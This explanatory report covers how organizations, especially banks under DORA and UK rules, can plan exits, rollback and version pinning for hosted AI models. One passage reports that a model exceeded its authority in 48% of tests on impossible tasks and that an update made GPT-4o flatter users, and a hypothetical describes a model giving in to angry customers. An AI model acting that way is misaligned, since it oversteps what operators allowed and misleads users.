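# Exit plans and rollback for organizations that depend on a third-party AI model

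## How a hosted model can change under the organization that uses it

A hosted AI model runs on another company's computers, and customers reach it over the internet. The customer holds no copy of the model. The company that runs it can alter it, replace it or stop offering it while the customer's software keeps sending the same requests. Two forms of preparation limit the damage. Rollback means returning to an earlier version or configuration after a change has gone wrong. An exit plan is a documented and tested plan for leaving a provider while keeping the service running, and bank regulators already require one for important outsourced work.

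### Who controls what

A program calls a hosted model through an application programming interface (API), an agreed format for requests and answers. Each request contains some text, standing instructions (the system prompt), a few settings and the name of a model, such as `claude-sonnet-4-6`. The name is only a label, and the customer cannot see what computations the provider runs when it receives a request with that name.

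The provider, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, develops the model and decides how it changes. The host serves the model to customers. One company may do both, but a cloud service often hosts another company's model and makes some of the decisions itself. Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud set their own retirement dates for the Claude models they operate, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*. Microsoft lets its cloud customers choose, for each deployment, whether to take every new default version automatically, upgrade only when the current version expires, or refuse automatic upgrades. A deployment that refuses them stops working when the model retires. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) points out that Microsoft also switches on a content filter that OpenAI's own API lacks, so the same GPT-5 model can behave differently depending on where a customer buys it.

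Organizations often use a model through a software vendor's product. The file-storage company Box, for example, offers Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash inside its own product. The vendor writes the system prompt and chooses the settings, and changing either can make the results worse even if the model stays the same. This happened to Anthropic as the vendor of Claude Code, its coding tool. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes three changes to the tool in March and April 2026. One lowered the default amount of reasoning the model did before answering. Another was an instruction to be less wordy, which Anthropic added to the system prompt on April 16 and removed four days later because, together with other prompt changes, it had made the code worse. The underlying models and the API were unaffected, so customers who called the same models directly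 would not have had these problems.

The customer controls what it sends, which model name it calls, how it checks the answers, and what fallback it has ready. The fallback is the model or manual process that takes over when the usual model is unavailable.

A snapshot is a model identifier meant to refer to one fixed version. An alias is a name that the provider can point to a newer version without the customer changing anything. Pinning means configuring software to call a snapshot instead of an alias. The two can look alike. `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for a longer, dated name, whereas `claude-sonnet-4-6`, which also has no date, is itself a snapshot. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* treats the belief that it is an alias as a common misconception, and even Abraham and Bucknall, who write on this subject, list it among the aliases at one point. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a single,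 undated name for the company's most capable model of September 2026, under a heading that covers both snapshots and aliases, so customers have no separate dated version to pin.

### Four kinds of change

The simplest change occurs when a provider switches an alias, a name that can point to different models over time, to a new version. OpenAI uses the alias `chat-latest` for the model that currently serves ChatGPT, and its *Changelog* lists new versions under that name on June 24, August 6 and October 7, 2026. OpenAI recommends other names for production work. Google has similar "latest" names and promises two weeks' notice by email before each switch. Customers who choose such a name have agreed to the changes, at least in principle, but the person who chose it may no longer work at the organization.

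Second, a provider can change the system around a fixed version. A model's weights, the numbers that training produced, may stay the same while the provider revises a system prompt, adjusts a safety classifier (a separate program that screens requests and answers), sends requests to different machines or changes the precision of the arithmetic. Anthropic fixes the weights for each snapshot but does not promise to keep the infrastructure that serves them unchanged. It tells customers who notice odd differences in a stable model that an infrastructure update is the most likely cause.

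Changes to a provider's servers or code can seriously degrade a hosted model while customers keep calling it by the same name. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes two such cases. In August 2025, a routing error sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts, and a routine load-balancing change later raised that share to 16% in the worst hour. In the same weeks, Anthropic rewrote some code to fix a mismatch between 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic, and the rewrite exposed a compiler bug that sometimes removed the most probable next word from consideration.

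A silent update is a change to a hosted model that nobody discloses against a named version and date. A provider can make one without changing the weights, and a large change with a proper entry in the release notes does not count as one. The effect can also depend on whether the customer uses the web version or the API. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) reports that the web version of xAI's Grok 4 became much more approving of a pseudo-scientific text within two weeks of the first readings in October 2025, with no documented change of version, while answers through the API held steady.

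A provider can also retire a model, after which the model no longer answers requests. OpenAI calls this shutdown. The notice period is the time between the announcement and the retirement date. Anthropic told users of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on September 30, 2026 that the model would retire on November 30, and requests to a retired Claude model fail. Google has handled some retirements differently. On October 8, 2026, it deprecated `gemini-3.7-flash`, which it had released eight weeks earlier, and began routing requests for it to `gemini-3.8-flash`. This turned a name that customers had reason to treat as a fixed version into an alias.

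Writing about a similar plan for Google's Gemini 2.5 models, the trade publication Firerun argues in *Gemini 2.5 Calls Reroute to Gemini 3 on Dec. 1* (2026) that a reroute is worse than a shutdown. Its reason is that a shutdown causes errors on the first day, while rerouted calls mostly still return answers, from a different model at a different price. That seems right for an organization that monitors little besides errors, but a reroute at least lets an organization with no fallback keep working.

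Finally, a customer can lose access. Abraham and Bucknall report that Anthropic revoked OpenAI's API access in July 2025 under a contract clause about competing products. In June 2026, two Claude models became temporarily unavailable to everyone. Interruptions can also be much smaller, since OpenAI's automatic checks for misbehavior by GPT-6 Astra can stop a single conversation for review. A planned exit from a provider is one the organization chooses and schedules. If the provider fails or cuts off the service, the organization has to make a stressed exit, without a notice period.

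### What counts as behavior

A change in a hosted model's behavior can affect its accuracy, among other things. On September 25, 2026, OpenAI fixed a fault that had degraded how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna understood images, three days after their release, and advised customers who send images to run their evaluations again. The fix improved the models, but it made measurements taken during those three days out of date.

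A model's output format can change between versions even when its ability doesn't. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) compares how successive Claude models handled code that came with its own tests. Claude Haiku 3 kept all the small tests embedded in Python documentation, Haiku 3.5 deleted them all, and Haiku 4.5 kept them all again. Three earlier generations of the larger Opus model left out the tests in a piece of Rust code, while Opus 4.6 kept all 28, though every one of these Opus versions could write correct Rust. A company whose software relied on the tests being present, or absent, would have had a broken process even though the quality of the code had not dropped.

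A model's refusals and tone can also change. At launch, GPT-6 Astra would review code for security flaws but refused to write a working demonstration of an attack, and OpenAI planned to loosen its restrictions within weeks. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for May 28, 2026 announce an update to GPT-5.5 Instant, in ChatGPT and the API, that made its answers easier to read and less likely to run long or use bullet points. A firm that sends the answers out as letters would want to know about such a change, even though most people would welcome it.

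The remaining part is alignment, meaning whether the model acts as its users and operators (the organizations that build it into a service) intend. Alignment can differ greatly between versions. OpenAI tested whether models would exceed their authority when given difficult or impossible tasks. Without the safeguards used in normal operation, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra, released eight weeks later, in none. Updates can also make alignment worse. In April 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw an update that had made GPT-4o flatter its users.

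The provider's idea of how its model should behave also changes. OpenAI describes its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should act, as a "living document". In August 2026 it revised the guidance on false or unsupported premises, which a complaints department often encounters.

A shift in alignment can pass unnoticed because the usual test is a set of questions with known answers. Such a test records whether the model reached the right answer, but not what else it did on the way. It also rarely includes tasks that have no good answer, which is where OpenAI's two models differed. A new version could match the old one on every question in the set and still respond very differently when a customer pressures it, or when the honest reply is that nothing can help.

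### An invented bank

As an example, a hypothetical bank, with invented figures, uses a hosted model to sort customer complaints and draft the replies. It receives 1,000 complaints each working day, or 20,000 a month. Seven staff check the drafts, each working 7.5 hours a day and spending 3 minutes on each draft. Together they have 3,150 minutes a day, enough to check 1,050 drafts, 50 more than they need to.

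If the model disappears, the staff must read and answer each complaint themselves, which takes 15 minutes. The same seven people can then handle only 210 a day, so the backlog grows by 790 a day. Keeping up by hand would take 34 people. The bank has set its tolerance, the most disruption to the service it will accept, at a backlog of 3,000. The backlog reaches 2,370 after three working days without the model and passes the tolerance on the fourth, when it reaches 3,160.

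If the model comes back at the end of that fourth day, the staff will still need about 63 working days, or roughly three months, to clear the backlog. They can check 1,050 drafts a day, but 1,000 new complaints arrive daily, so the backlog shrinks by only 50 a day.

The bank's other risk is that the model keeps working but behaves differently. Suppose an update leaves the sorting as accurate as before but makes the model more likely to give in to angry customers, so that 30 more drafts a day offer compensation the bank would not have offered. Each reviewer sees about 143 drafts a day, and about four of those would be affected. A careful reviewer might correct all four without noticing anything unusual. Nobody would have a reason to suspect the model unless someone counted the offers across the whole team.

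### Which remedy fits which change

The bank can pin a snapshot instead of using a moving alias, which takes little effort and lets it choose when to move to a new version. Pinning doesn't prevent changes in the system around the snapshot. The bank has to detect those by sending the same test cases at regular intervals and comparing the results. It usually can't reverse them, since only the provider or host can roll back its own servers. Anthropic took until September 2, 2025 to undo one faulty setting from August 25, which is longer than the hypothetical bank can operate by hand. The bank needs another model to fall back on while it waits.

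Because a model's retirement has a set date, the bank can test the replacement beforehand with a regression suite, a fixed set of test cases that it runs on every new version to find what has become worse. Moving early also leaves time to roll back. Microsoft, for instance, keeps the previous major version of a model available until its retirement date, so a customer who dislikes the new version can return to the old one until then, but a customer who moves on the last day can't.

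Pinning and rollback are useless when access ends without warning, because every version from that provider may have gone at once. The bank has to switch to another provider or to a model it runs itself, and it has three full working days before the backlog passes 3,000. That is probably too little time to choose a model, sign a contract and test the drafts, so the bank would need to have done all three beforehand.

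## What bank outsourcing rules require of an exit plan

Bank supervisors already expect a bank to start planning its exit from an important contract before signing it, which is the kind of preparation the hypothetical bank needs. Any organization that depends on a hosted model can borrow the supervisors' rules, though the rules were written with other suppliers in mind and leave some gaps.

### Why supervisors require a way out

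The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. Under Article 28, a firm that buys information and communication technology (ICT) services stays "fully responsible" for its own legal obligations. A bank therefore can't excuse unanswered complaints by saying that another company withdrew a model.

Third parties cause a third of ICT failures, according to the first annual report under DORA (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*). One failure can also affect many firms at once, as a cloud infrastructure outage did to numerous financial firms in October 2025 (Morrison Foerster, *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*). DORA defines ICT concentration risk as depending so heavily on one supplier, or a few related ones, that a failure could stop a firm from delivering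 critical functions or endanger the EU's financial stability. A bank might reasonably accept a small chance of losing its supplier for a week, but its supervisor has to consider the combined effect if twenty banks accept the same risk with the same supplier.

Banks already depend considerably on outside AI. A survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how UK financial firms treat customers, found third-party AI in 53% of high-materiality systems (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). In the euro area, nearly nine in ten significant banks use generative AI, according to *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (The Brussels Times, 2026). The article covers a speech by Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, on September 30, 2026, and describes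 the risk that firms relying on similar models will all react in the same way.

### What DORA requires

Under Article 28(7), a bank must be able to end an ICT contract in any of four circumstances:

- The supplier has significantly breached the law or the contract.
- The bank's monitoring has turned up something that could alter how the outsourced work performs, such as a material change in the arrangement or in the supplier's own situation.
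- The supplier has shown weaknesses in managing ICT risk, particularly in keeping data available, authentic, intact and confidential.
- The contract, or something connected with it, has left the supervisor unable to supervise the bank effectively.

The monitoring ground for termination suits a hosted model best because it covers anything capable of "altering the performance" of the work. It can apply even if the provider has kept its promises, the service has stayed up, and the change isn't for the worse. But a bank that doesn't watch its model's behavior will rarely be able to use this ground. The right to terminate is also less useful than it looks, since a customer who pays by the request can usually just stop sending requests. It is more useful to a customer who has committed to a year's spending, but that customer still needs a replacement for the model.

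Article 28(8) deals with that second problem for services that support a "critical or important function". The bank must have an exit strategy that covers supplier failure, "a deterioration of the quality of the ICT services provided", disruption caused by bad or missing service, any material risk to the continued use of the service, and termination on the grounds above. The bank must be able to leave without disrupting its business, falling short of its regulatory duties, or harming the continuity and quality of its services to clients.

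Springlex's *Article 28 General principles* (2022), an unofficial copy of the article, gives the rest of its paragraph on exit plans. The plans must be comprehensive, documented, sufficiently tested and periodically reviewed. A bank must also identify alternatives, prepare a transition plan for moving the service and its data elsewhere or in-house, and have contingency measures that keep the business going. For the invented bank, the alternative would be a second model that it has already tried on complaints. The transition plan would cover the contract, the rewritten prompts and the changes to its software. As a contingency measure, the bank would answer complaints by hand for the three days that the tolerance allows.

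Article 10 of the binding *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1773* (2024) requires a documented exit plan for each contract, with periodic review and testing. The plan must account for unforeseen and persistent interruptions, inappropriate or failed delivery, and unexpected termination of the contract. It must be realistic, feasible, and based on plausible scenarios and reasonable assumptions, and its schedule must fit the contract's exit and termination terms.

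An exit plan fails Article 10 if the bank needs 90 days to choose, test and install a replacement but the contract lets the provider end the service after 60 days. The bank can negotiate longer terms or do a month's work in advance. Advance work is probably safer because financial firms often struggle to get tailored terms from suppliers of standard services, according to a recital reprinted by Springlex.

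Writing one exit plan per contract can hide a shared weakness. A bank that buys the same Claude model directly from Anthropic and through Amazon Bedrock has two contracts and needs two plans. Each plan could name the other contract as its alternative, but both would fail if the provider withdrew the model everywhere, as happened to two Claude models in June 2026. The Commission's regulation gives banks reason to check for this, because a bank's policy must consider whether its services are concentrated on a few suppliers and how easily it could transfer each service given the "technology specificities".

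The regulation also requires a bank to assess whether sanctions, embargoes or similar measures could stop a supplier from delivering the service or the bank from receiving it. The bank must do this before signing with any supplier that is located, or keeps data, outside the EU. Such a disruption is a plausible scenario for a European bank that buys directly from an American AI provider.

### The British approach to planned and stressed exits

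*SS2/21* sets out what the Prudential Regulation Authority expects of the UK banks and insurers it supervises when they outsource. Chapter 10 applies to material arrangements, meaning those that could affect a firm's soundness, resilience or ability to meet its legal obligations. A firm must prepare separate plans for a planned exit, made for commercial, performance or strategic reasons, and a stressed exit, such as one after the supplier becomes insolvent. The chapter is mostly about stressed exits, which it treats as a last resort when a firm can't manage disruption in other ways.

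The regulator has no preferred form of stressed exit. A firm may bring the work back in-house, transfer it to an alternative or back-up supplier, or use any other viable method, as long as its important services keep running. The choice affects staffing, and a table of good practice among insurers includes working out whether an in-house service would require more people and where they would sit. At the invented bank, answering every complaint by hand takes 34 people, so it would have to find 27 more. Running an open-weight model on its own machines would take far fewer reviewers, but it would require hardware and engineers that the bank may not have.

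Firms should also consider measures that would work only temporarily. One is a contractual right to keep using the service for a transitional period after termination. Another is escrow, in which an independent party holds a copy of the technology and releases it to the customer if an agreed event occurs.

Escrow works fairly well for ordinary software, where the deposit is source code that another engineer can compile. For a closed AI model, the provider would have to deposit the weights, probably its most valuable asset, and the bank would need the machines and software to run them. If the weights are released only on insolvency, escrow doesn't help when a solvent provider changes its model. A right to keep using the old snapshot during a transition is a smaller request and would help in more situations. DORA's recitals favor something similar, a mandatory period during which the supplier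 keeps providing the service while the customer moves.

The Prudential Regulation Authority expects a firm to begin its exit plan before it outsources, while it is still assessing the supplier. The firm should also define then which indicators, if breached, may trigger an exit. The invented bank needs an indicator well below its tolerance, a backlog of 3,000, because complaints keep accumulating during the switch. Suppose switching to another model takes two working days. If the bank decides to switch at the end of the first day, the replacement starts on the fourth morning with 2,370 complaints waiting. If it decides a day later, the backlog reaches 3,160 before the replacement starts. The bank therefore has to set an indicator that is breached on the first day, when the backlog is only 790, about a quarter of the tolerance, and a manager could easily argue for waiting.

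A firm must also define success in advance by measurable criteria such as cost, functionality, time and its tolerances for important services. Functionality is easy to neglect in an emergency, when any working model may seem good enough. If the replacement writes slightly worse drafts that take 3.5 minutes to check instead of 3, the bank's staff can handle only 900 complaints in their 3,150 minutes a day, while 1,000 new ones arrive. If that replacement took over on the fourth morning, the backlog would grow by 100 a day from 2,370 and pass 3,000 on the tenth day after the original model disappeared. A sensible criterion for this bank would be a checking time of at most 3.15 minutes, which would keep the backlog from growing.

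American guidance is less prescriptive. In 2023 the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued joint guidance on third-party relationships, which treats termination as the last stage of a relationship's life cycle. Under the guidance, a bank may move the activity to another supplier, bring it in-house or discontinue it. Discontinuing it is a useful option for AI features that a bank added for convenience. The invented bank, for example, could stop using a model to draft replies to complaints, though its staff would still have to answer them.

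### When a hosted model falls under the rules

DORA defines ICT services as digital and data services that a supplier provides through ICT systems "on an ongoing basis". A model that answers requests through an API every working day seems to fit this definition. The recitals support this reading, since they call for a broad understanding of the term and name software and data analytics among the services covered. An open-weight model that a bank downloads once and runs itself is harder to call an ongoing service, although any machines the bank rents to run it would qualify.

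The strict exit rules apply when the model supports a critical or important function. A function is critical or important if disrupting it would materially impair the firm's financial performance or the soundness or continuity of its services. It also qualifies if its "discontinued, defective or failed performance" would materially impair the firm's compliance with its authorization or with financial services law. Defective performance includes work that continues but goes wrong.

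At the invented bank, the function to classify is complaint handling, not letter drafting, which wouldn't be critical on its own. Staff can't keep up with complaints without the model. If the law requires the bank to answer within a fixed time, losing the model would soon put it in breach. The case for classifying complaint handling as important is strong, and the model clearly supports that function.

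This dependence can grow gradually. A team may start using a model as a convenience and keep its old staffing, then let people go as the model's drafts improve. Losing the model then becomes more disruptive, even though the contract and the software have not changed. DORA partly addresses this by requiring a firm to tell its supervisor in a timely manner when a function has become critical or important. The Commission's regulation also requires a firm to have a method for deciding which services support such functions, and to specify when it will review the result. A firm could sensibly carry out that review when it cuts the number of people who could do the work by hand.

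British rules are less clear about whether using a third-party AI model counts as outsourcing. The Prudential Regulation Authority defines outsourcing as an arrangement in which a supplier performs a process, service or activity that the firm would otherwise do itself. SS2/21 lists "off-the-shelf" machine learning models, alongside hardware and open source software, among purchases that may fall outside this definition. That example fits a model delivered as a product better than one that a provider runs and keeps changing. A hosted model that drafts a bank's letters every day looks much more like outsourcing, though a firm that wanted lighter duties could argue otherwise.

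A firm would gain little by showing that an arrangement falls outside the definition of outsourcing, because it has to assess the materiality and risk of every third-party arrangement. If an arrangement outside the definition is material or high-risk, the firm's controls must be as robust as those for outsourcing of equivalent importance. The controls may take a different form, so the firm can design them around a model's behavior.

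Both sets of rules also apply to a supplier's subcontractors. The Commission's regulation covers those that support critical or important functions. Under the British statement, a firm should hear about material changes in subcontracting early enough to assess the risk and object before they take effect. So a vendor that builds its complaints tool on one provider's model should warn the bank before moving to another provider's. It is less clear that the vendor must also warn the bank before moving to a newer model from the same provider, because the subcontractor stays the same, even though the tool's drafts might change just as much.

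### Changed behavior as deteriorating quality

Article 28(8) probably covers a model that stays available but produces worse output. It lists deteriorating quality separately from the supplier's failure and from business disruption, so the phrase would be redundant if it only meant outages. The same paragraph protects the "quality of services provided to clients" as well as their continuity. In August 2025, Anthropic's routing error and compiler bug degraded Claude's answers while requests still went through, which seems to count as deteriorating quality.

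The provider and the customer may disagree about what counts as worse. If the invented bank complained about the 30 extra compensation offers a day, the provider might truthfully reply that the update raised the model's scores on every test the provider ran. Deterioration has to be judged against a baseline, which DORA leaves largely to the contract and the bank. Article 9 of the Commission's regulation requires contracts to specify key indicators for monitoring the supplier's performance. The bank then judges performance and quality against the contract and its own policies.

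If the bank's contract has indicators only for uptime and response time, both will show no problem while the model drafts 600 unwarranted offers a month. Adding an indicator for sorting accuracy wouldn't help, because accuracy hasn't changed. The bank needs to track the behavior it cares about, such as the share of drafts that offer compensation, which would rise by three percentage points in this example. A provider with many customers is unlikely to put one customer's compensation rate into a contract. But the bank's own policies also count under Article 9, so the bank can set the standard itself and treat a breach as a trigger in its exit plan.

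Some changes make a model neither better nor worse but still break the software that reads its output. A new version might, for example, put the reference number at the end of a letter instead of the beginning. "Deterioration" doesn't describe that well. The termination ground in Article 28(7) uses the wider phrase "altering the performance", which fits better, and a bank would do well to use it in its own plan.

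DORA defines an ICT-related incident as an unplanned event that compromises the security of network and information systems and also harms data or the firm's services. A model that has become too generous harms a service but does not obviously compromise security. The change could therefore justify leaving the provider even if the bank has no clear duty to report it as an incident. Supervisors who rely on incident reports would then learn little about shifts in model behavior, even if several banks had noticed the same one.

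### What the rules leave out

The exit rules cover the end of a contract, but a hosted model version often ends while the contract continues. When Anthropic retires a snapshot, the customer's account still works and newer models are available. A bank could have an excellent plan for leaving Anthropic but none for the far more likely retirement of the one model it uses. The simplest fix is to add a section for each model version to each contract's exit plan.

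Article 28, Article 10 of the Commission's regulation and chapter 10 of SS2/21 prepare a firm to leave a supplier whose service has gone wrong, but none of them provides for rollback. In the days after a bad update, the easiest remedy is usually to return to the same provider's previous version. A bank that followed the text closely might spend its effort on a second provider and never ask whether it could return to the previous snapshot.

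The distinction between planned and stressed exits also fits AI models badly. The British statement lists performance as a reason for a planned exit, and its examples of a stressed exit are supplier failure and insolvency. Suppose an update makes the model reveal one customer's details in a letter to another. The bank would have to stop using the model immediately, even though the provider is solvent and still answering every request. This exit would be as urgent as a stressed one, but the statement would class it as planned because the cause is performance. The bank's plan should classify exits by how much time is available rather than by the supplier's financial health.

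Moving data, a large part of leaving a cloud service, is a smaller part of leaving a model. DORA requires plans to remove the service and the relevant data from the supplier and transfer them "securely and integrally". The invented bank keeps its own complaints and sends the text with each request, so it has little to retrieve. It would like to take the model's behavior with it, meaning the way the model sorts borderline cases and the tone that reviewers have learned to expect, and no export file contains that. It can take its prompts, its test cases and a record of past drafts, which together let it judge how closely a new model matches the old one. (A bank that has paid the provider to train a custom version has more to lose, because the resulting weights usually stay with the provider.)

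Periodic review may also be too slow. Under DORA, at least once a year, a firm must test the systems behind its critical or important functions and its management must review the policy on ICT contracts. Google deprecated `gemini-3.7-flash` eight weeks after releasing it. A plan that named this model as a fallback could have gone out of date well before the next annual review. The British statement has a more suitable rule, which is to review plans when developments change whether an exit is feasible, such as new alternative suppliers or better tools for moving. The announced retirement of either the main model or the fallback should count as such a development.

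Both sets of rules depend on information from the supplier. DORA requires reporting channels that keep a firm's management informed of planned material changes at its suppliers and their likely effect. The Commission's regulation also requires periodic reports and, where appropriate, notice of incidents. None of these requirements help when a provider updates a model without announcing it, because the firm has no information to report to management. The provider might not regard a revised safety classifier as a material change.

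Finally, each firm plans its exit as though no other customer will leave at the same time. If a popular model disappeared, many of its customers would turn to the same two or three alternatives at once, and those providers might not have enough capacity for them. The good practices for insurers in SS2/21 include proposals to act together with other insurers that use the same supplier. That could help when the supplier is a shared administrator of insurance policies, but when thousands of companies use the same model, a bank would do better to reserve capacity beforehand or keep a model that it can run itself.

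### Whether supervisors oversee AI developers directly

EU and UK authorities can designate suppliers as critical to the financial system and oversee them directly, which could let them see things that no single bank can. As of early December 2026, neither the EU nor the UK had designated a specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic.

The EU's three financial supervisory authorities published their first list of critical ICT third-party providers on November 18, 2025 (EIOPA, *European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers*, 2025). The 19 companies on it include Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. At a conference in Paris on December 2, 2026, regulators signaled that oversight could eventually extend to AI specialists, according to PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026). Business Quarter's *European regulators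 consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that officials thought dedicated AI developers were likely to meet the criteria in future, and that Marc Andries, the joint oversight director for DORA, indicated that AI companies had expressed interest in joining the framework, though there is no timetable.

In the UK, Parliament's Treasury Committee recommended in January 2026 that the government designate the major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties by the end of the year. The government has acted on the cloud part of that recommendation. Its first four designations took effect on July 13 and covered units of Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle. On November 17 it added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3. Wraight (2026), in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, describes these five as the second group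 in a rolling program.

Microsoft, Google and Amazon all host AI models, and Google develops its own, so overseers already have some reach into the AI business. But British oversight covers specific systemic services, not a company's whole operations. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* says the oversight is further limited to the resilience of services to UK financial firms, and that designation is not the same as authorization. None of this suggests that anyone is checking whether Gemini's answers to complaints have changed from one month to the next.

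Designating the AI developers would still be useful. An EU overseer can request information, investigate, inspect and issue recommendations, with financial penalties in some circumstances. It could ask a developer for its records of model changes and compare them with what several banks had noticed. Banks would keep their own duties, including continuity planning, as Business Quarter points out.

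The authorities drew on the registers of ICT contracts that every firm under DORA must keep when they chose the 19 critical companies. UK firms will have to report more detail about their third parties from 2027, according to Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system*. If a bank uses a model inside a vendor's product and records only the vendor, the authorities will underestimate how much the financial system depends on the model's developer, and the bank may not know that it needs a plan for losing the model.

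## Finding the models in use and pinning their versions

An exit plan can cover only the models that an organization knows it uses. Most organizations will have to search for the models they use, because teams adopt them separately and vendors add them to products. Once an organization has a list, it can pin the version of each model as far as the provider allows.

### Where to look

Every request to a hosted model costs money, so billing records are a good place to start. Since August 4, 2026, OpenAI has let customers group their usage and costs by API key, the secret code that a program sends to identify its account. The records show which models are in use, but they show which application depends on each model only if every application has its own key. The search should go back a full year, because a program that runs only for the annual accounts may not appear in last month's figures.

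The invented bank can check these records against its own workload. Suppose it handles 20,000 complaints a month and sends one request for each. If the records show only 14,000 requests under the complaints key, the other 6,000 must be going through a different key or a cloud host. OpenAI's models have been available in Amazon Bedrock since June 2026, so even a bank that uses only OpenAI's models may need to check bills from both OpenAI and Amazon.

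The next step is to search code and configuration files for model names, which can vary by platform for the same model. Claude Haiku 4.5 is `claude-haiku-4-5-20251001` on Anthropic's API and `claude-haiku-4-5@20251001` on Google Cloud, while Amazon Bedrock adds the prefix `anthropic.` to its Claude names. Amazon also sells Claude Platform on AWS, a separate service that uses Anthropic's names unchanged, according to AWS's *Available models*. A search for a fragment such as "claude" will catch all of these. It may miss models on Microsoft's Azure, where the code calls a deployment by a name the customer chose, so the bank should also list the deployments in its Azure account.

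The inventory needs each model's host and exact identifier. Abraham and Bucknall found that Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API in April 2026, but Bedrock listed it until September. On OpenAI's developer forum, one customer had to ask whether the retirement of `gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07` covered only that snapshot or the whole `gpt-5-mini` family.

It should also record where the prompts are stored. OpenAI used to let customers keep reusable prompts on its servers, but in June 2026 it announced that it would shut the feature down on November 30. A team whose only copy was there had to retrieve it before then.

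### Models inside purchased software

A bank can't find a model inside a vendor's product by searching its own code, so it has to ask the vendor. *Building AI for the Financial Sector*, published by the Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME), a trade body, makes eight recommendations to vendors, drawing on the experience of several global banks. AFME's members complain that vendors add AI features without consulting them, although a bank must assess the risk of each feature, however minor, before using it.

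AFME wants vendors to disclose all generative AI in their products and any AI used in their own work and supply chains, which would include a law firm's use of AI to draft documents. It also wants them to give as much notice as possible of new AI features and release them separately from other changes. Otherwise a bank may have to delay a useful update, such as a security fix, while it assesses an AI feature in the same package. AFME discourages vendors from exaggerating their use of AI because the claim alone obliges a bank to carry out an assessment.

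The most useful recommendation for an exit is an off switch for AI features that the bank can set by user or group. If a document tool starts producing poor summaries, the bank can turn off the summaries and keep the tool. The switch is much less useful where the work depends on the model. If the invented bank turned off its drafting model, its staff would fall behind the same day.

AFME asks for openness about a model's architecture, data and training, but doesn't specifically ask vendors to name the snapshot they call or to warn customers before changing it. A bank should add both requests to its questions and ask them more than once. A customer that had recorded Gemini 3.7 Flash as the model inside Box's product would have had reason to ask again in October, when Google began sending requests for that model to its successor.

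### How to pin at each provider

To pin a model, the bank finds an identifier that the provider documents as fixed and puts it in one configuration file that all its programs read. It also sets the other parameters explicitly and logs the model name returned with each answer. Finding the right identifier is the hard part, because the naming rules differ.

| Service | Example of a pin | Example of something that can move |
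|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | `gpt-5-2025-08-07` | `gpt-5.6`, `gpt-5.3-chat-latest` |
| Claude API, before Claude 4.6 | `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929` | `claude-sonnet-4-5` |
| Claude API, Claude 4.6 and later | `claude-sonnet-4-6` | No aliases of this form |
| Gemini API | `gemini-3.8-flash`, until Google deprecates it | `gemini-flash-latest` |
| Azure | A chosen version with `NoAutoUpgrade` | A deployment with automatic upgrades |
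| Amazon Bedrock (Claude) | `anthropic.claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929-v1:0` | Aliases belong to the Claude API |

**OpenAI** marks a snapshot with a full date in the model's name. A name with only a version number can be an alias, as `gpt-5.6` is for `gpt-5.6-sol`. OpenAI released `gpt-5.3-chat-latest` on March 3, 2026 and pointed it to a newer ChatGPT model 13 days later. Customers can manage a list of permitted models through OpenAI's administrative API. A list of only snapshots should stop a colleague from calling an alias by accident.

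**Anthropic.** Snapshots from before the Claude 4.6 generation have dates in their names, and later ones don't. The older models also have undated aliases, which Anthropic usually points to a new snapshot within a week of its release. Anthropic releases any update to a model's weights or configuration under a new identifier. A bank that required a date in every model name would therefore wrongly reject `claude-sonnet-4-6`, which is a pinned version.

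Google's "latest" aliases can point to unfinished models. In January 2026, Google pointed both `gemini-pro-latest` and `gemini-flash-latest` to previews, which weren't yet generally available. A name such as `gemini-3.8-flash` is the best pin on the Gemini API, but it may hold only until Google deprecates the model. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which reproduces Google's announcements, lists two redirects in December. Requests for `gemini-2.5-pro` began going to Gemini 3.8 Flash on December 1, and requests for `gemini-4-argon`, released on October 13, will go to `gemini-4-carbon` from December 15.

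Google Cloud sells the same models under different rules. It says requests for a retired model typically fail, so it may suit a customer who would rather get an error than a different model. Its model names are no clearer, though. `gemini-2.5-pro` appears in both columns of Google Cloud's table of automatically updated aliases and the stable versions behind them.

**Azure.** The customer pins a model version in the deployment's settings by selecting the version and setting the upgrade option to `NoAutoUpgrade`. In a reply to *Version update* (Gusain, 2024), a Microsoft employee quoted documentation in which the option defaults to automatic upgrades. With automatic upgrades, the deployment moves to a new default version within two weeks of Microsoft naming it. Setting the option explicitly is safer because Microsoft's tools show an unset option as null, which is easy to overlook. These options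 apply only to Standard deployments. Microsoft has separate guidance for provisioned deployments, where a customer reserves capacity.

`NoAutoUpgrade` leaves a deployment without a model when its version is retired, so it is the better choice only if somebody is watching the retirement date and has a replacement ready. Otherwise, the invented bank would probably be better off with `OnceCurrentVersionExpired`, which installs the current default on that date. The bank can manage only three days without a model, and its reviewers check every draft.

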